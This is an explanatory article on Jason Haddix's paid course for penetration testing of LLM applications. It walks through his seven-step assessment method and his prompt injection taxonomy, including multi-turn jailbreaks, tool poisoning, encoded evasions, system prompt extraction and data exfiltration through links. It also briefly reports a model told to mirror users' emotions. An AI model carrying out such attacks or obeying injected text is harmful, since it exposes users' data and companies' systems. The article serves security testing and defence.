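# Jason Haddix's "Attacking AI" course on penetration testing of LLM applications

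## What the course is and what kind of test it teaches

*Attacking AI* is a two-day commercial course for security testers, taught by Jason Haddix of Arcanum Information Security. It teaches penetration testing, or pentesting, of applications built on large language models (LLMs). In a pentest, the tester tries to break into a system with the owner's permission and reports the flaws. LLMs are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they generate text in response to the text they receive. Companies connect them to customer records, internal documents and software that can take actions.

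Arcanum sells the full course material and does not publish it. Public information about the content comes from the syllabus on the company's sales page, Haddix's talks, interviews and newsletter, and Arcanum's free resources.

### From bug hunting to an AI course

Haddix came to AI from web hacking. He described his career to the podcaster Joe South in *Hackers Cracked AI Security*, around the end of 2025. He began as a pentester at a consultancy in Southern California, led testers at HP, and then worked for Bugcrowd, a platform where companies pay outside hackers for the flaws they report. He had already hunted bugs there himself, and was its top hunter in 2016, according to The Phillip Wylie Show's *Jason Haddix*. He then spent three and a half years as security chief of the video game publisher Ubisoft and a year at the security firm BuddoBot. After that, he announced his own company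 in *What I'm Doing Next*, an issue of his newsletter Executive Offense, and promised new training in "practical AI" for 2024.

The AI course follows the pattern of an earlier one. Haddix told South that he had watched bug bounty hunters look for flaws that ordinary web pentesters missed, many of them in code that runs in the visitor's browser. He collected the hunters' tools and techniques in a talk called the Bug Hunter's Methodology at the hacker conference DEF CON. The talk grew too long for its slot and became a workshop, then a one-day course, then the two-day class on which he founded Arcanum. The AI classes came next, one on assessing AI systems and one on using AI in security work.

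Companies that had taken the classes asked Arcanum to test their systems, so Haddix built a consulting arm. He says the business is now split about evenly between training and consulting, and that AI pentests had been the biggest consulting service for a year when he spoke to South. The course draws on this consulting work. *Attacking AI* (2025), the course listing for a conference held by the web security non-profit OWASP, advertises case studies and tactics from Arcanum's client assessments in 2024 and 2025. Haddix also said he needs two weeks of intensive research to update the class each time he teaches it.

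Students therefore hear about systems that real companies run, which has some value in a field where much of the practice material consists of puzzles. But the clients in Haddix's public accounts are mostly unnamed, so outsiders must rely on his account of what happened. He also sells the kind of test the course recommends.

### Two days, twelve modules

The latest known run was online, on 22 and 24 September 2026, from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. each day. Arcanum's sales page, *Attacking AI*, lists a price of $2,000 and describes a mix of lectures, discussion and hands-on labs. Students need intermediate knowledge of cybersecurity and a basic grasp of AI. Afterwards they get recordings, and they have access to private Discord channels shared with students of Red Blue Purple AI, the sister course on using AI for security work. Arcanum gives no refunds because, it says, the content is proprietary,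 but anyone who cannot attend gets the recordings.

Haddix also taught the course at OWASP Global AppSec USA on 4 and 5 November 2025. OWASP rated it intermediate and sold the training ticket separately from the conference ticket. Another Arcanum sales page, also titled *Attacking AI*, lists the same price and twelve modules for a run on 17 and 18 April, but doesn't give the year.

The first three modules cover which industries are adopting AI, how they build their AI systems, and threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. These modules include a group exercise on a company's AI deployment. Modules 4 and 5 cover attacks on the model. Students learn prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules. The only lab named in the syllabus is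 in these two modules. Module 4 also distinguishes "logical" injection, written in ordinary language, from gradient-based fuzzing, in which a program uses the model's internal numbers to search for strings that push the model towards a chosen output.

Module 6 covers privacy law, ethics and the responsible disclosure of flaws. Module 8 covers attacks on the application around the model, especially its APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data. Three more modules survey other people's work, including MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and OWASP's list of the ten main security risks in LLM applications. Module 11 covers defences and incident response. The last module presents Arcanum's own step-by-step assessment procedure, with a checklist.

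Judging by the syllabus, the course is a broad survey that ends with its own testing method. Its fourteen scheduled hours leave little more than an hour per module, even before breaks, and the syllabus does not show how Haddix divides the time. The syllabus is also a poor guide to how current the teaching is, because Haddix says he constantly rewrites the class, yet the two sales pages list the modules in identical words.

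Haddix also gives a free talk called "Attacking AI". In Executive Offense's *Cons, Content, and Giveaways!* he describes the talk as a one-hour "highlight reel" of the two-day course, says he revises the talk all the time, and shares the slides. He gave it online in July 2025 for another training company (Antisyphon Training's *Attacking AI Version 1.1 with Jason Haddix*, 2025) and as a keynote at BSides Seattle in 2026 (Conference Intel's *Attacking AI*, 2026). The talk and the course are easy to confuse because Antisyphon's description of the free hour and OWASP's description of the paid two days match almost word for word. Praise for "Attacking AI" may therefore come from someone who heard only the talk.

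### How an LLM application is put together

Suppose an online furniture shop adds a customer-service assistant to its website. The assistant can develop through Haddix's stages of AI adoption, which the notes to his interview in Simply Defensive's *From Blue Team Challenges to AI Innovations* list as custom bots, then retrieval, then agents.

The shop's chatbot starts as a custom bot. When a customer types a question, the shop's server adds it after a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is normally hidden from the customer. Here the developer has instructed the model to be polite, discuss only furniture and never promise a discount. The server sends the combined text to the model, often over the internet to the company that runs it, and displays the reply on the page.

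This bot has no information about the shop's current delivery times or return rules, so the developers add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They put the shop's policies, product sheets and customer reviews into a document store. When a question comes in, software searches those documents for related passages and adds them to the prompt so the model can answer from them.

Finally, the shop turns the assistant into an agent, meaning a model that can take actions by calling tools. The developers' prompt describes tools for looking up an order, changing a delivery address and issuing a refund. When a customer reports a broken lamp, the model produces a short structured request for the refund tool. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model uses it to write its answer. Only the software accesses the payment system, and the access rights the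 developers gave it limit what a successful attacker can do.

A careful company also installs guardrails, which are filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. All of this sits inside an ordinary website, with parts such as logins, databases, chat logs and a screen where staff read past conversations.

The system prompt, the customer's question, the retrieved reviews and the tool results all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from information. A customer can type a false instruction directly, or someone else can plant one in a product review for the retrieval software to fetch, which is called indirect injection. Testers also have to consider that most of the assistant is not AI and can have any of the faults that websites had before AI.

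### AI pentest, AI red teaming and web pentest

Haddix calls a test of the whole assembly an "AI pentest." At the furniture shop, the tester would check whether a planted review can trigger a refund and whether the refund tool verifies that the order belongs to the person asking, and would look for ways to read other customers' conversations. Such a leak need not involve the model. Haddix told South about a client whose chat feature streamed every user's conversation to anyone who opened the browser's developer tools.

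Haddix uses "AI red teaming" in a narrower sense, to mean trying to get a model to produce harmful or forbidden output, such as abuse or instructions for making a drug. He described it to South as a subset of the field, and Coconote's *AI Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), a set of notes on a video interview with him, also describes it as a small part of security testing. If the furniture assistant insults a customer, that is a red-team finding. A pentester would record it too, but would worry more if the assistant refunded a stranger's sofa, even if its replies were polite.

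Others draw a similar line. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, quoted in CISO Series' *The Difference with AI Red Teaming is We Added the Word AI*, argues that traditional red teaming tries to break into systems while AI red teaming examines outputs. But the usage is not settled. Microsoft's AI Red Team covers both classic security and AI-specific harms, according to Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*. OWASP's listing contrasts the course with "academic AI red team content", which is fair to a service that only collects bad answers but would not be fair to Microsoft's team. A company that buys a test learns more from the list of components in scope than from what the test is called.

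Independent sources support the wider scope. In *AI pentest scoping playbook*, the security practitioner devansh criticizes "AI red teams" that run a few prompt injections and declare victory, and consultants who relabel an ordinary pentest and miss 80% of what an attacker could reach. The playbook gives no measurement for the 80% figure, which seems rhetorical. In *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, Van Tuyl (2026), writing for SpecterOps, another security firm, says that much of the real risk he sees in AI systems comes from familiar security failures, now in systems with more reach and autonomy. Van Tuyl also sells security services, so he is not disinterested, but he has no stake in Haddix's course.

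Even if most of the faults are familiar, an ordinary web pentest doesn't test the model adequately. A web developer can define what a valid order number looks like and reject everything else, but a chat box has to accept any sentence a customer might write. According to the notes from Simply Defensive, Haddix therefore regards input validation as a losing game for LLMs and wants the industry to stop treating AI security like traditional web application security. This is broadly consistent with Van Tuyl's observation, since the old skills still find the flaws around the model, but testing the model itself requires new skills.

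Testing an LLM application also requires different evidence from an ordinary pentest, where one successful attack proves the flaw because the same input will produce the same result tomorrow. CYPFER's *From hype to actual deployment* points out that prompt injection is less reliable. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so an instruction hidden in a review might trigger the refund on one attempt and fail on the next. A tester has to repeat the attack and report how often it worked, and a single failure does not show that the shop is safe. CYPFER also lists attacks with no precedent in web testing, such as reconstructing a model by querying it repeatedly, or corrupting its behaviour by tampering with its training data (data poisoning). The syllabus covers data poisoning under threat modelling, though a shop that rents its model from a large AI company has little control over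 how that company trains it.

### The free practice labs

Anyone can practise part of this without paying. When Arcanum first ran the course, it emailed students a list of links so they had something to attack between sessions. The list grew, and the company opened it to everyone, as Haddix explains in Executive Offense's *The Arcanum AI Security Resource Hub*. At launch the hub had 23 labs, along with competitions, testing tools and bug bounty programmes that accept reports on AI systems. By July 2026 it had 71 labs, all free to use or run on one's own computer, according to Haddix's *Free AI Security Labs Update!*.

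Other companies and volunteers built most of the labs; Arcanum selects them and checks the links. Haddix suggests starting with a beginner's game such as Gandalf, by the security company Lakera, and then working through injection techniques one family at a time. Once direct injection feels easy, he suggests moving on to labs with agents and tools, then to automated scanners, and finally to competitions and live bug bounty targets.

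Some labs cover more of an AI pentest than others. In several labs from Arcanum's earlier, 23-lab version of the hub, players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password, which is good practice in prompt injection but leaves out the rest of the application. Prompt Airlines, by the security company Wiz, is closer to the furniture shop because players manipulate an airline's customer-service chatbot to get a free ticket. Auto Parts CTF covers more, combining several linked models with ordinary web faults, including one that lets a user open another person's records by changing a number in a request. Haddix works through it on camera in NetworkChuck's *become an AI HACKER (it's easier than you think)*, and the video's chapter list describes it as "a REAL AI pentest".

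## How the course maps an AI application's attack surface

The sales page for *Attacking AI* calls the testing procedure in the last module the "Arcanum LLM Assessment Methodology" but doesn't name its steps. Most of what is publicly known about them comes from other people's summaries of Haddix's talks and interviews. His newsletter, Executive Offense, confirms the general direction in *Post Hacker Summer Camp Issue Pt 1*, which describes a 2025 keynote on finding inputs and then attacking "the entire stack, not just the model".

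The fullest list of steps is in AI Fire's *Becoming an AI Hacker Is Shockingly Easy*, a March 2026 newsletter article that retells Haddix's conversation with the YouTuber NetworkChuck. The seven steps are to identify the inputs, attack the surrounding ecosystem, red-team the model, attack the prompt engineering, attack the data, attack the application, and pivot to other systems.

Haddix's public material is inconsistent about the number of steps. OWASP's listing for *Attacking AI* advertises a "seven point methodology" without naming the points, while NetworkChuck's description of the 2025 video gives six. Coconote's summary of that video lists six steps, with none for the application. Video Highlight's summary, *Hacking AI is TOO EASY (this should be illegal)*, combines attacking the application and pivoting in one item. Haddix probably sometimes counts the application as a separate step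 and sometimes combines it with pivoting. Neither the sales page nor OWASP's listing explains the difference.

### The seven steps at the furniture shop

AI Fire calls the order logical without defending it, but most of it follows from how these applications are built.

The tester first lists every route by which text, files or speech can reach the model, since each is a place to try an injection. At the furniture shop, these include the chat box and possibly product reviews, photos of damaged goods and the note field on an order. Some routes are hard to see from outside. For example, a model may sort the messages sent through an ordinary-looking contact form. The early repository for Arcanum's *Prompt Injection Taxonomy* therefore included sample probes for finding such forms. OWASP's *Prompt Injection Testing*, a test procedure, also includes the results that tools return and anything received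 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

Anything the tester leaves out at this step weakens every later one. The security firm NVISO (2026) describes a team that filtered its inputs and scanned its outputs, yet missed malicious text that came in through the document store. That route wasn't in the test plan, so nobody tested it. At the shop, this step produces mostly an inventory, not a list of flaws, though the tester would already warn the owner that anyone can feed text to the assistant by writing a review.

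The ecosystem is whatever the developers use to build, run and connect the assistant. AI Fire lists APIs, cloud settings and integrations. The abstract of Haddix's February 2026 webcast for the RSA security conference, *Attacking AI*, adds plugins, automations and supply-chain components. Coconote's notes also list LangChain and CrewAI, two popular software kits for building agents, as a source of weaknesses. The tester looks for exposed services and for accounts with more access than they need. For example, the shop's developers may have left their prompt-logging tool open to the internet, which would let the tester read every customer's chat without prompting the model. This step is worth doing early because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves and may turn up details that make the later attacks easier.

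Next the tester tries to make the model itself ignore its safety rules, which is AI red teaming in Haddix's narrow sense. He told South that he belongs to BT6, a group that tries to jailbreak models within 24 hours, though he credits most of the work to its leader, known as Pliny, and a few others. An abusive poem about a customer would be a minor finding at the shop. But the tester also learns what the model refuses and how firmly, which helps in later steps, when the tester tries to get the same model to do other things it shouldn't.

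The model's maker trained those safety rules into it, but the shop's developers wrote the system prompt. In the prompt engineering step, the tester tries to extract that prompt or make the model break the rules in it. At the shop, a finding would be that the assistant promises a forbidden discount or reveals its instructions. Revealing them may do little harm by itself, but the prompt also describes the assistant's tools, so the tester learns what to attack next.

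Haddix says he got OpenAI's GPT-4o to leak its system prompt by having it create a "magic card", according to Video Highlight. The prompt included an instruction to mirror users' emotions, which he connected with the complaints about flattery that began soon afterwards.

The data step concerns the document store behind the assistant, usually a vector database that finds passages similar to the question (Thacker, 2025). An attacker can extract information from the store or plant instructions in it. A customer who asks about delivery times might get a passage from a confidential supplier contract, because someone loaded it into the same store as the return policy. An attacker can also plant instructions in a review, and AI Fire points out that a single poisoned document can affect every later query that retrieves it. Test results for this step go out of date quickly, because a retrieval system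 that is safe with one set of documents may leak personal information once the company adds another, as devansh warns.

The application step is closest to an ordinary web pentest. The tester examines the web pages, the login sessions and the business logic, meaning rules such as who can get a refund and when. The tester might find that a customer can open a stranger's chat by changing a number in the address bar, or that code in the assistant's replies runs in the browser of an employee who reads the conversation. Attacking the model first helps because the tester then knows how to control what it writes.

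Pivoting means using the access gained in a first break-in to reach connected systems. Suppose the refund tool's key also gives access to the shop's whole accounting system. A tester who starts in a chat about a broken lamp can then reach the payroll, and the owner will probably care about this more than anything else in the report.

### The taxonomy of prompt injection

The seven steps cover where to attack, and the Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy, a free interactive catalogue published by Arcanum, covers ways to attack the model. OWASP's listing includes it among the resources Haddix presents in the course. The taxonomy sorts its entries into four parts, as he explains in Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy v1.5*. Intents are the attacker's goals, techniques are the methods of manipulating the model, evasions are ways to disguise the attack from filters, and inputs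 are the places where the attack enters the system.

Suppose a tester wants the furniture assistant to praise pineapples, a harmless result that is easy to recognise. The intent is to make the assistant talk about something outside its job. The technique is a story in which the assistant plays a greengrocer. The evasion is to write the story in Morse code, so that a filter for suspicious English words doesn't catch it. The input is a product review.

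The tester can then change one part at a time. If the shop's filter blocks the story in English but lets it through in Morse code, the filter needs to be improved. If the story fails in the chat box but succeeds in a review, the shop is probably checking what customers type but not what its own software retrieves. A tester who only collects clever prompts would have more trouble telling these two faults apart.

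The fourth part has varied. The early repository had only intents, techniques and evasions. According to a daily.dev summary of Haddix's 2026 conference talk, the fourth part was "utilities", which AI Fire describes as small add-ons for getting past particular guardrails. The daily.dev summary also calls the scheme "Metasploit-inspired", after a standard hacking toolkit in which testers combine ready-made parts.

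Starting from intent suits a tester, who knows what the attack is for, better than it suits a defender. HiddenLayer, a security company with its own taxonomy, argues that nobody can observe an attacker's intent in a prompt. A defender reading the shop's logs would see the greengrocer story and the Morse code but would have to guess what the attacker wanted.

### Version 1.6.1

Arcanum released version 1.6.1 around July 2026. In Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1*, Haddix reports that the catalogue grew from 107 to 172 entries, with 41 new techniques, 12 new evasions and 9 new intents. The other three additions are presumably inputs. He writes that single messages telling a model to ignore its previous instructions are "no longer where the action is". His favourite additions fall into three groups.

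Multi-turn attacks spread the manipulation over a conversation. In Crescendo, the attacker starts with innocent requests and escalates gradually until the model produces something it should have refused. In Echo Chamber, the attacker plants ideas early and later gets the model to cite its own earlier answers as justification. In History Fabrication, the attacker forges earlier turns instead of working through them, so that the model appears to have agreed already.

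Attacks on agents exploit their tools. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does. A tool can also work as expected until the company trusts it and then turn malicious, which is called a Tool Rug Pull in the taxonomy. In a Confused Deputy attack, the agent uses its own access rights to fetch something the attacker could not reach directly. The planted review that triggers a refund at the furniture shop is an example.

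The third group targets reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. One entry, Chain-of-Thought Spoofing, covers fake reasoning that steers the model to the attacker's conclusion.

The reference codes may matter more to working testers than the new entries. Each entry now has a permanent code, such as PIT-T-29 for Crescendo, which a tester can cite in a report and the client can look up. Most entries also list the names used by other frameworks, including those of OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and the US standards agency NIST. Haddix doesn't say which NIST document he means, but a likely one is NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Other labels show whether an attack works directly, indirectly or both ways, and whether it requires access to the model's internals. A tester at the shop, which rents its model, can skip attacks that require this access.

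The size of the catalogue is a weak measure of its quality. CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* lists more than 220 techniques, but the two companies may divide the same attack into techniques differently, so the totals are hard to compare.

According to Video Highlight's summary of the 2025 video, Haddix mentions 9.9 trillion possible attack combinations. Most of them may not work on any given system, and Haddix says in the video that many jailbreaks stop working reliably once companies patch their models. The summary doesn't include a calculation. Even with the 172 entries of 2026, choosing one from each of the four parts gives at most about 3.4 million combinations, so the trillions presumably come from using several techniques or evasions in one attack. With so many combinations, a tester can't try everything by hand, and a filter that blocks a list of known prompts will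 miss many variants.

### Whether AI pentesting is new

A company with a good web pentester may wonder whether it needs a separate method for AI. Van Tuyl, who runs consulting services at SpecterOps, mostly finds familiar flaws. He says much of the routine is also the same, with testers taking over an account, seeing what it can reach and moving on to the next system. He cites the Salesloft Drift incident, in which attackers stole credentials connected to a chatbot and used them to reach other systems and sensitive data, without any exotic attack on the AI. The main new things, in his view, are prompt injection, which he compares to manipulating a person, and the model's unpredictable behaviour.

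devansh argues that testing AI is "just fundamentally different" from web pentesting. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (2025) supports this with a technical reason. Programmers write explicit rules for classical software, and it fails in repeatable ways. AI systems learn statistical patterns from data, so an attacker can tamper with the data or craft inputs that exploit the patterns. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) also treats the traditional approach as a poor match for how AI systems behave.

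Both views fit parts of the Arcanum method:

| Step | What web and network testers already do | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | List forms, uploads and APIs | Any document or tool result the model reads can carry instructions |
| Ecosystem | Check cloud settings, keys and access rights | New kinds of software to check |
| Model | Very little that is comparable | Jailbreaks, with results that vary between attempts |
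| Prompt engineering | Look for leaked configuration | Rules in plain language that an attacker can argue with |
| Data | Check who can read and change the store | Stored text that acts as a command |
| Application | Test logins, sessions and business rules | Replies that can carry a web attack |
| Pivot | Reuse stolen access to reach other systems | An agent that may do this on the attacker's behalf |

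The ecosystem, application and pivot steps are mostly the familiar work Van Tuyl describes. The model and prompt engineering steps fit devansh's view best, and the input and data steps need both kinds of skill. devansh's list of what to test includes cloud storage, containers and poorly managed passwords, which ordinary testers have checked for years, so "fundamentally different" is too strong a description of the whole job.

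Van Tuyl and devansh also disagree less than it seems. Van Tuyl is talking about where most of the flaws are, while devansh is talking about what an ordinary test would miss, so both can be right. Suppose the shop's refund tool never checks who owns an order. This is an old kind of mistake, fixed with an ordinary access check. But customers can't call the tool from the website, so a web tester might never examine it. An AI pentester can reach it through the model by planting a review. Van Tuyl describes a similar overlap in "Clinejection", a case involving the coding assistant Cline that combined indirect prompt injection with a weakness in the software supply chain.

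This favours the middle position Ajayi takes in *AI Red Teaming Methodology*, written for the security firm Hacken, that traditional testing remains necessary but testers must add AI-specific work. The Arcanum method does roughly that. None of these writers compares the method with an ordinary pentest of the same application, so the number of extra flaws it finds is unknown.

The method also seems less complete for agents than for chatbots. devansh treats autonomous agents as a separate layer and asks how they plan, what they remember and how they work with other agents. Arcanum's seven steps don't cover these questions separately. If the furniture assistant remembered customers between visits, an attacker might plant a false instruction in its memory for it to act on days later. A tester could cover this under data, but would have to think of it themselves. The new agent techniques in the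 taxonomy help with that. Haddix writes that agents with tools are the area he watches most closely.

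## The flaws it looks for and the defences it recommends

Most of the flaws in Haddix's public cases fall into three categories. In system prompt leakage, an outsider reads the system prompt. In data exfiltration, information the application holds, such as customer records or other people's chats, reaches someone who should not have it. In tool abuse, an attacker makes the application do something its owner did not intend, such as change a record or issue a refund.

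The three often occur together. Suppose the furniture shop's system prompt describes a tool for looking up orders. A customer who extracts the prompt learns that the tool exists, then gets the assistant to look up strangers' orders and copies their addresses. If the tool can also change an address, the customer can redirect a stranger's delivery. Reading the addresses is exfiltration and changing them is tool abuse, though the same badly restricted tool causes both.

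### Leaked system prompts

A model receives its system prompt as text, along with the conversation, so it can repeat the prompt. Developers often tell it not to, but that is only one more instruction for an attacker to get around. Antisyphon Training's slide set *AI LLM Red Teaming* (2026) also lists two less direct methods. An attacker can work out the rules by testing what the model refuses, or find parts of the prompt in error messages and debugging output.

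The "magic card" that leaked GPT-4o's prompt, presumably one for the trading card game Magic: The Gathering, shows why a ban on repeating the prompt is hard to enforce. A filter for questions about system prompts would have found little to flag. The publisher's description of NetworkChuck's video confirms that Haddix tells this story, but the details come from automated summaries by Video Highlight and Coconote.

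That leak probably did OpenAI little harm. The programmer Simon Willison, who extracted the prompt for ChatGPT's study mode, writes that OpenAI mostly doesn't seem to try to keep its system prompts secret. He tried several approaches and got the same text each time, which persuaded him that it was real. Testers need a check like this because a model can generate a plausible but fake prompt. Neither summary of the magic card story mentions such a check.

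Some of Haddix's clients faced a greater risk because they had put API keys in their prompts. An API key works like a password for software. Anyone who has the shop's key for its delivery company can send requests straight to that company, bypassing the shop's guardrails. Conference Intel's *KEYNOTE*, an AI-generated review of Haddix's 2025 talk at DEF CON, mentions "hardcoded keys in system prompts" among his cases. According to a daily.dev summary of a later talk, he extracted system prompts and API keys from healthcare and automotive companies' AI systems.

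Haddix confirms part of this in his newsletter, Executive Offense. He writes that he used prompt injection to get into a healthcare company's internal systems, and that at another company he leaked API keys and accessed Jira, which tracks work, and Salesforce, which holds customer records. He doesn't say whether the leaked keys gave him access to those two systems.

How serious a leaked prompt is therefore depends on what the developers wrote in it. If the shop's prompt only tells the assistant to be polite and discuss furniture, the leak hardly matters. A description of the tools helps with the next attack, and a working key is a serious flaw in itself. An in-between case might be an instruction to accept any return if the customer threatens to write a bad review. It contains no password, but it will cost the shop money once customers know about it.

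Antisyphon Training advises developers to assume that the prompt will leak and to keep keys and personal data out of it. This is usually easy. For example, the software that issues refunds can store the key, so the model only has to supply the order number.

In *The New Artificial Intelligence*, an early PlexTrac webinar, a speaker who appears to be Haddix applies the same reasoning to training data, saying that no system instruction can protect it because someone will eventually extract it with a clever prompt. This claim is too strong, since models don't memorise everything they are trained on, but it is still a sensible rule for deciding what to train a model on.

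### Data leaks that need no clever prompt

In two of Haddix's cases, data leaked without any prompt injection. He told South about a company that tried to make its model smarter by connecting it to Salesforce, its support tickets, its internal wiki and its inventory of IT systems. When he asked which model it used, the company said OpenAI's, which meant it was sending all of this data to OpenAI.

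The description of NetworkChuck's video mentions a similar case, a Slack sales bot that exposed Salesforce data. The case may involve the same client, although Haddix didn't mention Slack to South. According to Video Highlight, Salesforce data went to OpenAI because the engineering and security teams communicated poorly.

Whether sending data to OpenAI counts as a leak depends on the company's contract with OpenAI and on what the company has promised its customers. Haddix told South that the answer depends on how much risk a company will accept, and that many companies choose Microsoft's Copilot because they already trust Microsoft with their other software. The main fault in the Salesforce case seems to be that nobody had decided which records could leave the company. A tester can find such problems by asking where the model runs and what data it receives.

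The chat feature that streamed everyone's conversations is a clearer leak. The application sent its chat logs over a WebSocket, a connection that lets a server keep pushing data to a browser, without separating one user's messages from another's. The page may have displayed only the user's own chat even though the browser received everyone's. The server should have checked who was entitled to each message before sending it, because a safer model or a better guardrail wouldn't have prevented the leak.

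Other leaks start with the model. Haddix demonstrates one method, link smuggling, in which the model encodes private data in a web address that leads to the attacker's server. When a browser requests that address, for instance to load an image, the data goes with the request. An output filter that recognises an ordinary credit card number may miss an encoded one.

A website can reduce this risk by refusing to load images from unfamiliar addresses, but data can also leave through a service the company trusts. In Executive Offense's *AI Under Fire*, Haddix describes a flaw that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found after Anthropic let Claude's code-running tool make network requests. An attacker could send data out through Anthropic's own file service, which a list of forbidden websites might not have stopped.

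### Abuse of tools and agents

*From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch, 2025), a slide deck from the Black Hat security conference, reduces tool abuse to three conditions: untrusted text enters the system, the text can manipulate the model that processes it, and the model's output goes to a tool that acts on it. At the furniture shop, the text is the planted review, the model is the assistant, and the tool is the refund tool. The shop needs both customer reviews and the model, so the easiest place to intervene is between the model and the tool.

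According to Video Highlight, the Slack sales bot's API calls had no input validation and its permissions were too broad. Coconote adds that overly broad keys let attackers write notes. Both are automated summaries of the same video, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. If the summaries are right, a bot that only needed to look up customers could also change their records. An attacker could plant a note that misleads a salesperson or gives instructions to an AI system that later reads it.

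The security company's case is better documented, because Haddix described it to South in his own words. The company used a model to add background information to security alerts, and the model's agent could search the internet for hacking groups and their campaigns. Arcanum used prompt injection to make the agent fetch data Arcanum had prepared and bring it into the system. Haddix said the company hadn't considered this threat and that the attack wasn't complicated.

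The attack could do damage even if nothing was stolen. If the planted data described a real attacker's server as harmless, analysts who relied on the system might ignore a break-in. Cutting off the agent's internet access would have stopped the attack but also kept the agent from doing its job. The company could instead have labelled outside information as unverified and kept it apart from its own records until someone checked it.

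The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes it easier to give a model this kind of access. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to a model. Video Highlight and Coconote both report that Haddix worries about weak access control in these servers. For example, the shop might install one so that the assistant can read product sheets, but the server might let the assistant open any file on the machine.

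Outside reports show that this can happen. AuthZed, a company that blogs about MCP breaches, describes two flaws from August 2025 in Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server, which is supposed to confine a model to chosen folders. The flaws let attackers reach files outside those folders and run code. AuthZed also describes a flaw in another MCP program, downloaded more than 437,000 times, that let a malicious server take over a computer connecting to it. Companies therefore have to be careful about the servers they connect to as well as the ones they run.

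The Hacker News (2025) reported a further flaw, in Anthropic's developer tool MCP Inspector, that could let an attacker take complete control of the developer's machine. It was rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. All of these flaws were mistakes in particular programs, which their makers can fix. They don't show that the standard itself is broken, or how common weak access control is among MCP servers.

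The more access an agent has, the more damage an attacker can do through it. In *AI Under Fire*, from January 2026, Haddix discusses Clawdbot, a personal assistant that people install on their own computers. It can run commands, read and change files, and use a browser in which the owner is already logged in. It also connects to messaging apps. On WhatsApp, every incoming message becomes input for the agent, so a stranger can try to give it instructions by sending a message.

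Haddix passes on advice from the technology entrepreneur Rahul Sood to run the Clawdbot agent on a separate machine and give it only what one would give a new contractor on the first day. Clawdbot's developers deliberately left out guardrails. Haddix respects their honesty about this but thinks many users don't realise what they are accepting.

### The layered defence

Haddix told South that he sometimes has no great answer when clients ask how to stop the attacks he has just shown them. He recommends defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can stop what another misses. His list has seven parts:

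- a guardrail on what goes into the model
- a classifier on what comes out
- traditional pattern-based filters on the web application
- output encoding, which makes a browser display the model's reply as text instead of running it as code
- a model trained to be safe
- security instructions in the system prompt
- access controls on databases and agents that depend on who the user is.

In Executive Offense he groups his defences more simply into the web application, the model, and the data and tools. The groups protect against different flaws:

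| Defence | What it can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web security | Strangers reading each other's chats; replies that run code in a browser | Manipulation in everyday language |
| Filters on input and output | Known injections; recognisable keys or card numbers in a reply | Disguised text and new attacks |
| Safety training and instructions in the system prompt | Casual attempts to extract the prompt or misuse a tool | A persistent attacker |
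| Least privilege for users, keys and agents | Changes by a bot that only needs to read; access to strangers' records | Misuse of access that the job requires |

None of these defences would necessarily have kept the Salesforce data from going to OpenAI. Least privilege would have reduced the amount sent, since a sales bot rarely needs the company's IT inventory, but someone still had to decide what an outside company could receive.

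Haddix's recommendation to check inputs is compatible with his view, in the notes to his Simply Defensive interview, that input validation is a losing game, because the two can apply to different inputs. Even if the shop can't restrict what customers type, it can easily require that a refund request contain a valid order number, that the order belong to the logged-in customer, and that the amount not exceed the price paid. These checks work even when an attacker controls the model completely.

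Filters offer much weaker protection. Haddix distinguishes classifiers, which assess the purpose of a conversation, from guardrails, which block recognisable injections as a firewall blocks suspicious traffic. He told South that both are currently "pretty weak". Attackers get around them with the evasions in Arcanum's taxonomy, which then listed about 60. In one of the few cases with a named target, he got past the guardrails on Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus by changing how the text was encoded, according to daily.dev.

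Kroll, another consultancy, supports Haddix in *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities*. It reports that it frequently found prompt injection flaws in its AI security tests, and it calls designing suitable guardrails "extremely challenging". Like Haddix, Kroll sells such tests, and it doesn't say how many systems had the flaws.

Each extra filter also slows the system down, and Coconote notes that the delays add up when several agents work together and each needs protection. A strict filter can also block honest customers. Someone who writes to the shop that the assembly instructions are wrong and should be ignored might look like an attacker.

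Antisyphon Training also recommends that a person approve any action that is sensitive or can't be undone, and that testers find out which actions go ahead without approval. The list Haddix gave South doesn't include this protection. The shop could issue small refunds automatically and have an employee check the large ones. This would limit the damage from a planted review, provided the employee checks the order itself rather than relying on the assistant's summary.

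### How much protection the layers give

Haddix told South that he doubts anyone will ever be able to guarantee that a model with the current architecture is completely safe against its own users, because models are designed to answer people's questions. He said that even with every layer of defence in place, a company only gets to "98 percentile".

Haddix was speaking around the end of 2025, when GPT-5.2 was current, but researchers quoted by Willison (2026) in June were no more optimistic. They blame "role confusion", in which a model mistakes who a piece of text comes from, and found that a change almost invisible to a person can completely alter the model's judgement. They expect defenders to keep blocking one injection only to meet the next unless models learn to perceive these roles properly. This is a more specific reason for pessimism than Haddix's own remark about answering questions.

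The figure of 98 is harder to support, and Haddix cites no test for it. He calls it a percentile, which is normally a rank, so he might mean that such a company is better protected than 98% of others. In context, he more likely means that the layers stop nearly all attacks. Even then, the remaining 2% could refer to attempts or to attackers, and the difference matters a great deal.

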